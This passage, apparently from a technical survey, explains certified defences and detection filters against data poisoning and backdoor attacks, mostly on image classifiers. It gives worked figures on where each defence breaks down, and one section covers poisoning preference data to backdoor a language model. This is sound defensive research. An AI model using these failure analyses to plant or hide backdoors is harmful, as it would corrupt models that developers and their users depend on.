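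Wang and Feizi tried the method on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with a vote of three networks and to 18.3% with a vote of 16, even though 16 voters can certify a prediction against at most eight changes, or about 0.0006% of the data. The loss was smaller when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100, with accuracy falling from 97.0% for a single network to 83.2% for 16. Wang and Feizi conclude that the number of parts a developer can use is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one model needs for acceptable accuracy.

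Training time is less of an obstacle. Each network was made narrower as the number of parts grew, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. Prediction was slower, taking about two minutes for 50,000 images instead of 15 seconds.

### Larger certificates from the same data

Some improvements keep the splitting and voting but account for the attacker's power more precisely. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses each sample several times. The developer splits the data into kd small pieces, copies each piece into d different subsets and trains a model on each of the kd subsets. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and a poisoned sample still reaches 1/k of the models.

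The gain comes from knowing which models each sample can reach. With k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 models and each sample reaches 16 of them. Suppose ten of those 16 vote "bird", four vote "truck" and two vote for something else. Changing all 16 votes to "truck" narrows the gap between "bird" and "truck" by 22, because each of the ten "bird" votes contributes two and each of the two other votes contributes one. Under the simpler proof, the figure would be 32. When the vote is unanimous, both proofs give the same figure, so the most poisoned samples a certificate can cover stays at k/2. Compared with Deep Partition Aggregation, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, but training took d times as much computation.

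Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random draw from the whole training set. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a draw of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) turns this into a certificate and proves that no larger one is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. On MNIST, it certifies 91.1% accuracy against 100 changed samples, counting an altered sample as one change rather than two.

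With a finite number of random draws, the bagging certificate holds only with high probability. Wang and colleagues compared Deep Partition Aggregation with certificates from random draws on CIFAR-10, though they noted that the threat models differ somewhat. Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of the test images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20. The certificates from random draws covered fewer than 40% and 25% respectively, with a 0.1% chance of error.

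Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change at once, instead of letting the attacker poison the data anew for each test image. They also replace the random draws with ones determined by a hash, which limits how many models any one sample can affect.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes only how the votes are counted. In the example above, 30 of the 250 models voted for neither "bird" nor "truck", so their votes did not affect the gap between the two. In a second round, every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. If the 30 split 24 to 6 in favour of "bird", the result is 184 to 66 and half the gap is 59 instead of 50. But the attacker can now also win by lifting two rivals above "bird" in the first round,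 or by helping a third class replace "truck" and then beat "bird" in the second. The certificate is the amount of poisoning that the easiest successful attack requires.

A run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted version, which trains several networks on each part and averages their scores before the vote. The table compares the boosted version with Finite Aggregation (d = 16) at the same amount of training.

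| Dataset and number of parts | Insertions and deletions | Share of the training set | Certified accuracy, Finite Aggregation | Certified accuracy, boosted run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 0.17% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| | 300 | 0.50% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| | 500 | 0.83% | 32.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 0.01% | 60.6% | 61.9% |
| | 20 | 0.04% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 20 | 0.04% | 37.6% | 39.5% |
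| | 60 | 0.12% | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 5 | 0.01% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| | 20 | 0.05% | 47.5% | 58.0% |

With 50 parts and 32 networks per part instead of 16, the boosted run-off certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 changes to the training data. The same doubling hardly helped on GTSRB. On photographs, none of these refinements gives a certificate against changes to anywhere near 1% of the training data.

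### When the attacker can change only labels

Certificates are much larger if the developer can trust the images and doubts only their labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi have a second method that learns general visual features from all the images without labels, then splits only the labels among the models. The developer assigns images to parts by their place in a sorted list, which a changed label can't affect, so each flipped label can affect only one model's vote instead of two. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, a single model was right 76% of the time, compared with 23% without the shared features. The combined vote was right 89% of the time, and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the training set. On MNIST, the median was 645, or 1.1%.

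For the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a specialised form of this method certified 95.5% accuracy against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007 (46%), close to the one-half limit. Presumably the images fall into two groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each group represents.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) takes the same approach to data whose items are linked, such as the members of a social network. It separates items known to be clean from those that may be poisoned, and splits only the second group. Each item in that group must be assigned independently of the others in it.

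Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one flipped label gives the attacker control of a whole part's vote. For each model, they calculate how many flips it would take to change its vote to each rival class. They then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result, which is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly. With one type of model on CIFAR-10, the method certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it certified 356 flips with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200. When the parts are very small, one flip can change a model's vote, so the new certificate is no better than the old one.

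These results undercut the idea that strong certificates need many parts, but they cover only label flips, and the main calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The median of 219 is also lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi obtained with other models, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a more generous median that includes only correctly classified images.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10. It kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the total. A vote of 1,000 models under the old rule can't certify against more than 500 flips. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also covers certificates without voting.

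### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better ways of splitting the data and counting votes may bring little further gain. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify an input correctly, any defence that receives N samples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, n samples drawn at random will contain one poisoned sample on average.

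In the formal statement, n is the size of the smallest training set from which some learner gets the input right with at least a fixed probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and delete samples. The conjecture holds that such an attacker can reduce any learner's chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess by changing on the order of N/n samples on average. It covers only learners that respond to the data, which excludes one that always answers "bird". The number of changes needed depends on the test input. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so its prediction should take more poisoned samples to corrupt.

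Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three idealised tasks:

- A learner can already tell which samples belong together and only has to learn the names of k groups. It needs on the order of k clean samples, and an attacker can defeat it by poisoning a share of about 1/k.
- There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of m samples, and the lethal share is about 1/m. The rare species in the previous section is an example.
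- Each of k classes forms a round, normally distributed cloud. The learner needs on the order of k/Δ samples and the lethal share is about Δ/k, where Δ is small if the test input lies almost as close to the second-nearest cloud centre as to the nearest.

The two-worlds argument can be made more general. Suppose worlds A and B differ only slightly, so that the probability of any event differs by at most δ between them. A learner then needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean samples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from world A indistinguishable from data from world B by changing a fraction δ of the samples on average. As the worlds become more alike, the learner therefore needs more data, while the attacker needs to change a smaller share of it. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it for every task.

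If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer who gives each model about n samples has N/n models, and their vote tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned samples, which matches the limit up to a constant factor. Large improvements would have to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, a standard technique that trains models on randomly altered copies of each image. With stronger augmentation, models reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 from half as many images, and on GTSRB from a quarter to a third as many. The data could therefore be split into more parts, and at similar certified accuracy the vote tolerated attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB.

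Under the conjecture, the tolerable share of poison is on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of clean samples needed to learn the task. A task that needs 200 clean samples could tolerate a poisoning rate of roughly 0.5%, and one that tolerates 20% would have to be learnable from about five. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture doesn't specify the constant. They fit the result for the digits 1 and 7, where the features are good and there are only two groups to label. A handful of labels is enough for that task, and the certificate holds even if almost half the data is poisoned.

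In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that n is usually unknown and hard to determine. They add that the conjecture can be far too pessimistic when attackers only insert samples and only want to lower overall accuracy. They used the strongest known attacks on undefended linear classifiers, with 3% poison. Test error rose by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, by about nine on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron emails.

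### After the certificate runs out

Only an experiment can show whether an attack larger than the certificate succeeds. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors in ImageNet by adding a black square to randomly chosen images and relabelling them. They compared a single network with a vote among 16 networks, which can certify against at most eight changes.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success, single network | Attack success, vote of 16 |
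|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 0.0025% | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 0.01% | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 0.3% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The vote almost completely stopped the one-pixel attack with 3,843 poisoned images, 480 times the most that any certificate could cover, but it was useless against the large square with a third as many. The certificate guarantees nothing about either attack, because both use more poisoned images than it can cover.

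Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to the small number of poisoned images each network trains on. Splitting the data does not change the poisoning rate, but it reduces 1,281 poisoned images to about 80 per part, too few for a network to learn a one-pixel trigger. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data. However, 80 examples are enough for a network to learn a large square, which is an easier trigger.

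Voting has also worked against a much higher poisoning rate in a language model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack on preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to tune a model's behaviour. The attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs to inject a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, into the model's answers. With randomness set low, the attack succeeded between 9% and 36% of the time on a single model with about a billion parameters. When 20 models voted on each token (a word or piece of a word), it succeeded at most 1.6% of the time. With randomness set higher, voting reduced the highest success rate from 47% to 1.9%. No attack on the vote succeeded more than 3% of the time. The experiment used one attack framework, and an attacker who knew about the vote might design the poison differently.

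At still higher rates, the number of poisoned images in each part is no longer small enough to protect the vote. If 20% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, each part of 200 images would contain about 40 poisoned ones. If 40 are enough to teach a network the trigger, nearly all 250 models would learn it and vote for the attacker's class. The developer would see a near-unanimous result with a certificate of almost 125 samples. The certificate would be valid, since changing that many more samples would not alter the answer, but it would not cover the roughly 10,000 insertions that separate this dataset from the clean one.

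## Certificates from bounds on training and on outlier removal

Voting certificates stay small because their proof assumes that one bad sample can decide a whole model's vote. A developer who can limit how far bad samples move a single model doesn't need that assumption. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives such a limit for linear classifiers. It assumes an attacker who knows the clean data and the defence, and who can add samples but not alter or delete any. The developer discards every sample outside a permitted region and trains on the rest. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's average test loss, whatever the attacker adds.

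Two tests define the permitted region. A sample fails the sphere test if it is too far from the centre of its class, which is the average of the samples with that label. It fails the slab test if it is too far from that centre when distance is measured only along the line joining the two class centres.

### How the outlier-removal bound works

Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is zero for a sample that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin and at least 1 for a sample it misclassifies. The average loss is therefore never lower than the error rate. Training picks a model whose total loss on the data it receives is no higher than that of any other model the developer could have chosen.

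Suppose some reference model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted sample. The attacker adds 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. The reference model's total loss, divided by the number of clean samples, is then at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The trained model's total is no higher, and poisoned samples can't contribute a negative loss, so the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.09. It gets at most 9% of them wrong. In general:

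bound = average clean loss + r × largest loss on any permitted sample

r is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, and both losses are the reference model's. An algorithm searches for the reference model with the lowest bound by repeatedly finding the worst permitted sample and adjusting the model to it. Together, those worst samples form a real attack, so the developer can compare the bound with the damage that attack does.

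The bound rests on two assumptions. The model's loss on test data must be close to its loss on the clean training data, which requires a large enough dataset. Discarding outliers from the clean data must also make little difference to the model, because the calculation keeps clean samples that the filter would remove.

Calculating the bound requires a clean copy of the data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a dataset that may already contain poison. The bound doesn't extend to deep networks, whose loss is not convex.

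### True centres and poisoned centres

The results depend heavily on where the class centres come from. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the developer the true centres, which an attacker can't influence. They tested the defence on the MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7) and on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). When they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the combined dataset, the certified error was at most 7% on the digits and 10% on the photographs. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

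The formula does not change abruptly when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones. One half is not a natural limit here, because the true centres are the kind of outside information the symmetry argument requires.

The same defence failed when the model had to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. With 3% added poison, an attack raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the developer knew the true class centres. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most irrelevant to the task, and the two centres lie close together. An attacker therefore has many ways to build a harmful sample that passes both tests.

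In practice, a developer has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. The attacker can then put nearly all the poisoned samples at one point, which moves the average of their class towards that point. This rotates the line the slab test uses, so samples far outside the original permitted region pass. With 30% added poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The certificate remained useful on both datasets up to about 5% added poison, with an average loss of at most 0.12 on the digits.

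The same three researchers later attacked five common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. With 3% added poison, their attacks raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. A filter that removes isolated samples misses poison in a tight cluster, because each poisoned sample has close neighbours. Other filters rely on class averages, which 3% poison can hardly shift. To beat these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful samples that still pass.

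Discarding samples that the trained model fits badly doesn't help either, because the attacker can choose a bad model in advance and then pick poisoned samples that this model fits well. All the earlier attacks tested against the same filters failed, so a filter's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the filter.

A filter built from clean data can sometimes withstand any number of poisoned samples. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a logistic regression model that updates after each new sample, and an attacker who wants to steer it to a particular bad model. The direction of each update depends on the sample's features and label. If no weighted average of the updates the filter allows points from the starting model towards the attacker's target, the attacker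 cannot reach that target, however many poisoned samples they add.

If the filter allows even a small push straight towards the target, a simple attack succeeds quickly. A filter that limits only the size of the inputs always allows such a push. Limiting the distance to the class centre can prevent it if the limit is strict enough, but a strict limit also discards clean data. The guarantee also covers only the chosen target, so an attacker may still be able to produce other bad models.

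### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing makes a prediction stable by adding noise and taking the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies this to training labels. In principle, the developer flips each label at random with probability q, trains a model, records its prediction on the test input, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most common prediction. An attacker who has flipped a few labels changes little, because random flips would often have produced the same noisy datasets anyway.

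With two classes, a standard argument certifies the answer against k flipped labels as long as

k < −½ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)]

where p is the share of draws that the winning class takes. Every flipped label uses up the same fixed amount of the winner's lead, measured on a logarithmic scale. With q = 40% and p = 99.9%, the certificate covers 34 flips. It falls to six if the winner takes only 90% of the draws. Raising q to 45% while keeping p at 99.9% would increase the certificate to 137 flips, but models trained on such noisy labels are less likely to agree. A larger dataset helps only indirectly, by making it easier to learn the right answer despite the noise.

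### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing much about any one person's data. A randomised training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one training sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) observe in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that an attacker who alters, inserts or deletes k samples can therefore change that probability by a factor of at most e^(kε).

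Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 95% chance of classifying a photograph correctly, and ε is 0.1. After k changes to that data, the chance is at least 0.95 × e^(−0.1k). Applying the same rule to the 5% chance of a mistake gives a second lower bound on the chance of a correct answer, 1 − 0.05 × e^(0.1k), and the developer can rely on whichever bound is higher.

| Changed samples | Guarantee from the chance of success | Guarantee from the chance of a mistake |
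|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 86.4% |
| 20 | 12.9% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4.7% | None |
| 50 | 0.6% | None |

The guarantee stays above 50% for up to 23 changes, or about 0.05% of a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Halving ε would roughly double the number of changes, but it generally requires more noise in training, which makes the model less accurate. For a fixed ε, the number does not depend on the size of the dataset.

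These probabilities are over the random noise in training, which the attacker can't predict, so a developer who trains once may still be unlucky. Many private training methods meet only a weaker condition, which has an extra term, δ. For these methods, Ma and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, under which a finite number of changes might reduce the chance of a correct answer to zero.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough samples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Either the real protection is better than the guarantee or stronger attacks exist.

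### Tracking every model the attacker could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single neural network by tracking the range of values that each parameter could take under any permitted attack. Training starts from known parameters, so every range initially has zero width. Each training step then updates the parameters using the average gradient of a batch of samples. A sample's gradient indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that sample.

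At each step, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each sample could produce, given the current ranges. It assumes that the attacker has tampered with the n samples in the batch that would do the most damage, and widens the ranges to include every possible result. After training, a prediction has a certificate if the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

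If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, the developer must also clip the gradients, because a single extreme sample could otherwise move the parameters without limit. Suppose the developer clips every gradient to between −1 and 1 and uses batches of 10,000 samples. Replacing 100 samples in a batch can shift the average gradient by at most 100 × 2/10,000 = 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.02, this moves a parameter by up to 0.0004 per step, or 0.04 after 100 steps. Doubling the number of replaced samples would double these figures.

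The ranges also widen because uncertainty in the parameters makes the gradients of clean samples uncertain too, and this effect builds up from step to step. In addition, the calculation assumes the attacker can do the most damage to every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve. Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches or shorter training than usual. They tend to weaken rapidly as networks get deeper, and they are weaker for tasks with many classes.

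Sosnin and colleagues report one experiment in which the attacker could tamper with 100% of the training data for a network that predicted household electricity use, but could change each sample only by a limited amount. A bound of this kind does not protect against a vendor who fabricates the whole dataset.

Sosnin and colleagues considered an attacker who could flip labels on retinal scans. They first trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, using no scans that showed drusen, the rarest condition. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. Fine-tuning was guaranteed to improve the network's accuracy only if the attacker could flip fewer than about 600 labels per batch, which is 10% of the batch or 20% of its drusen scans.

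The limit of 600 applies to each batch separately. If 10% of the labels in a large dataset were wrong, a random batch would contain 600 wrong labels on average, so roughly half of the batches would exceed the limit and the certificate would not apply.

Sosnin and colleagues also compared their method with others on MNIST, using label flips only. It did better than randomised smoothing, which they describe as limited to linear models, but only for small numbers of flips. It never did better than a vote among 3,000 models, but it needs only one network, and training usually took less than twice as long as normal.

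### Certifying that a detector will find the poison

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate for a detector instead of a trained classifier. The developer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor. The detector then adds random noise to each image three times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger is a strong signal, so noise should hardly affect the prediction for an image that contains one. The detector flags the images whose predictions change least, using a threshold based on 100 images that the developer knows are clean.

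The claimed guarantee is that the detector catches every poisoned image whose trigger exceeds a certain size, measured as the overall change the trigger makes to the image's pixels. Lin and colleagues assume that noise always makes the attacker's target class less likely, and they exclude attacks with several triggers or targets. The claimed guarantee places no condition on the number of poisoned samples, so a sound guarantee of this kind could apply even to heavily poisoned data if the preliminary model had learned the backdoor.

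However, the published proof appears to establish the converse of the claim. The detector flags an image when the change in its prediction stays below the threshold, so the proof needs an upper bound on that change. It instead gives a lower bound, which gets smaller as the trigger gets larger. This implies that any image the detector flags must have a large trigger, but not that the detector will flag every image with a large trigger.

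With the main settings, the measured false positive rate reached 31%, although the theory limits the expected rate to about 6%. This may be because the preliminary model was trained on the suspect images but not on the 100 clean ones, so noise may affect the two groups differently.

As an empirical detector, the method did well in many settings, with recall on large triggers between 84.5% and 100% on four image datasets. Lin and colleagues report poisoning rates of only 0.3% and 0.4% for their standard attacks. They also tested an attacker who used a weaker trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. Against this attack, recall on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% when the classes were the same size, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

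The table gives the highest contamination at which each method still certifies something useful. The rows are not directly comparable because the attackers have different powers. The figures for smoothing and differential privacy come from the worked examples above.

| Method | Highest contamination | What the certificate still guarantees | What the attacker can do, and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
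| Outlier removal with true centres | 23% of all samples (30% added) | Error of at most 7% on digits and 10% on dogs and fish | Add samples; linear model, approximate bound |
| Outlier removal with centres from poisoned data | 4.8% of all samples (5% added) | Average loss of at most 0.12 on digits | Add samples; linear model, approximate bound |
| Smoothing over labels | 34 labels | One prediction stays the same | Flip labels; two classes, 99.9% agreement between draws |
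| Differential privacy | 23 samples, or 0.05% of 50,000 | At least a 50% chance of a correct answer | Alter, insert or delete samples; ε = 0.1 |
| Interval bounds, flipped labels | About 10% of each batch | Accuracy no lower than before fine-tuning | Flip labels; two classes, last layer only |
| Interval bounds, altered samples | 100% of samples | A limit on the prediction error | Change each sample by a limited amount |
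| RPP | None proved; tested up to 10% | Nothing, if the proof is flawed | Add a single trigger; needs a clean trusted set |

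## Filters that look for a suspicious minority

A developer who can't prove a model safe can still try to find and delete the poisoned samples. The four filters described here need no trusted data. The developer trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, lets it learn any backdoor, and uses its response to each training sample to pick out those that look unusual. The developer then deletes those samples and trains a new network on the rest.

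Three of the filters examine one class at a time, so the in-class share matters more to them than the overall poisoning rate.

### How a low poisoning rate can fill a class

Suppose an attacker picks images evenly from all K classes of a balanced dataset, stamps a trigger on them and labels them all "bird". If the dataset has N images and the poisoning rate is r, the bird class now holds rN poisoned images and (1 − r)N/K clean ones. The in-class share is therefore:

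s = r / (r + (1 − r)/K)

For CIFAR-10, where K is 10, the formula gives these figures:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Clean images left in the target class | In-class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4,950 | 9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4,750 | 34% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 53% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 71% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2,500 | 91% |

Poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class once the poisoned fraction of the dataset, r, exceeds 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of classes. That threshold is about 9% with ten classes, 2.3% with 43 and 0.1% with 1,000. A filter that works only when poison is a minority of its class can therefore fail even when more than 90% of the dataset is clean.

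The figures differ for other attacks. A clean-label attacker who alters only real birds can poison half of the bird class by altering 5% of the training set, as in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs. If an attacker spreads the poison evenly over all ten labels, the poisoned share of each class equals the overall rate. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below refer to the attack in the table, with ten classes.

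### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. In one of their examples, the attacker puts a sticky note on stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The network recognises a real speed-limit sign by the usual features of such signs, and a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the note. The filter tries to separate the two groups as follows:

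1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a label.
3. Group the images by label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
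5. Decide whether either cluster is poison. If so, delete it or correct its labels, and retrain.

The fifth step is the difficult one because k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. The quickest rule uses cluster size. In the experiments, clean classes often split fairly evenly, while poisoned images almost always ended up in their own cluster. A developer who believes the attacker controls at most a certain share of any class can therefore discard any cluster below that share.

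Suppose the developer sets the limit at 35% and the clustering is perfect. Once about 5% of the training set is poisoned, the poison makes up 35% of its class and the rule no longer removes it. At about 16%, the clean birds make up less than 35% of the class, and the rule deletes them instead.

A higher limit would discard too much clean data. Chen and colleagues report the cluster sizes for ten clean classes, and two of them split 70 to 30, so a limit of 35% would discard 30% of each. A limit of 45% would discard data from eight of the ten classes, and the filter would still fail once the poisoning rate reached about 7.6%.

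Another rule uses the silhouette score to check how well two clusters describe the class. The score is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. If it exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, the developer discards the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot poison more than half of the data. With ten classes, the rule therefore starts to discard the clean cluster instead at a poisoning rate of 9%. At 20%, it would delete all 4,000 clean birds and keep the 10,000 poisoned images. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) also describes the filter as removing the smaller cluster.

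Chen and colleagues got their best results from a rule they call exclusionary reclassification, which ignores cluster size. The developer trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The network should classify mislabelled stop signs as stop signs and real speed-limit signs as speed limits. The cluster's score is the number of images the network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 counts as evidence of poison.

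This rule could work on a poisoned majority, but it has other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested it on poison from at most three source classes. If the attacker draws images evenly from all ten, about a tenth of the poisoned cluster is real birds, and each of the other nine classes makes up another tenth. Even a perfect classifier would then give the cluster a score of about 1, which is the threshold. The rule may also flag the clean cluster as poisoned. When the developer leaves that cluster out, every remaining image labelled "bird" carries the trigger, so the new network is unlikely to learn to recognise an ordinary bird.

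A person can also inspect the clusters. In a test on film reviews, the attacker added the trigger word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The main topics in the smaller cluster included the trigger along with "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. Inspection can work whichever cluster is larger, but only if the labels are visibly wrong, which they are not in a clean-label attack.

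The filter separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly in these experiments, but Chen and colleagues never poisoned more than about a third of a class. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source library for defending models that includes the filter.

### Spectral Signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) ranks the images in each class instead of clustering them. The developer takes each image's representation, a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which the class varies most (the top singular vector). An image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned images the dataset could contain, removes 1.5 times that many images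 from each class, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains.

A one-dimensional example shows why the poison has to be a minority. Suppose a filter scores each image by its squared distance from the average. If nine clean images lie at 0 and one poisoned image lies at 10, the average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. If three clean images lie at 0 and seven poisoned ones lie at 10, the average is 7. Each clean image then scores 49 and each poisoned one scores 9, so the filter would discard the clean images first.

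In general, the distance from the class average is s times the gap between the two groups for clean images, and 1 − s times the gap for poisoned images. The table gives the resulting scores as multiples of the squared gap, ignoring variation within each group.

| Poisoning rate | In-class share | Score of clean images | Score of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
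| 10% | 53% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.01 |

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned from clean examples if the two groups' averages are far enough apart and less than half of the class is poisoned. For a finite dataset, their proof requires that less than a quarter of the class is poisoned. With ten equal-sized classes, poison placed in a single class reaches that limit when it makes up about 3% of the whole dataset. In their experiments, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, well below both limits.

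The procedure removes too many images even before the ranking reverses. It removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, which is the whole target class once poison makes up two thirds of it, at a poisoning rate of about 17%. The clean classes are emptied at a much lower poisoning rate, because the developer doesn't know which label the attacker targeted and removes the same number of images from each class. At a rate of 6.25%, CIFAR-10 would hold 3,125 poisoned images, and the procedure would remove about 4,690 images from every class, which is all that each clean class has left.

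Removing a fixed percentage of images avoids emptying the classes but leaves poison behind. Alex and colleagues, for example, remove the top-scoring 15%. If the developer applies this cut to each class, some poison must remain once more than 15% of the target class is poisoned, which happens at an overall rate of about 1.7%. This is true even if every poisoned image ranks above every clean one. At an overall rate of 5%, at least 1,400 of the 2,500 poisoned images would remain. At 20%, the ranking has reversed, so the 2,100 images removed from the target class could all be clean, which would raise the poisoned share of that class from 71% to 84%.

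#### Too little poison to notice

The filter can also fail when the poison is very rare, because a few images hardly affect the direction in which the class varies most. Suppose the representations of clean birds have a variance of 4 in one direction, which reflects the background, and 1 in another. The trigger shifts an image by 5 units in the second direction. If a share s of the class is poisoned, the variance in that direction rises by 25s(1 − s). When s is 20%, the total is 5, so the filter picks the trigger direction. When s is 5%, the total is only 2.2, so the filter picks the background direction and removes birds with unusual backgrounds.

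The proof by Tran and colleagues also requires more separation between the clean and poisoned groups as the poison becomes rarer. The squared gap between the two groups' averages must be at least 6σ²/s, where s is the poison's share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. The gap must therefore be at least about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work with a smaller gap.

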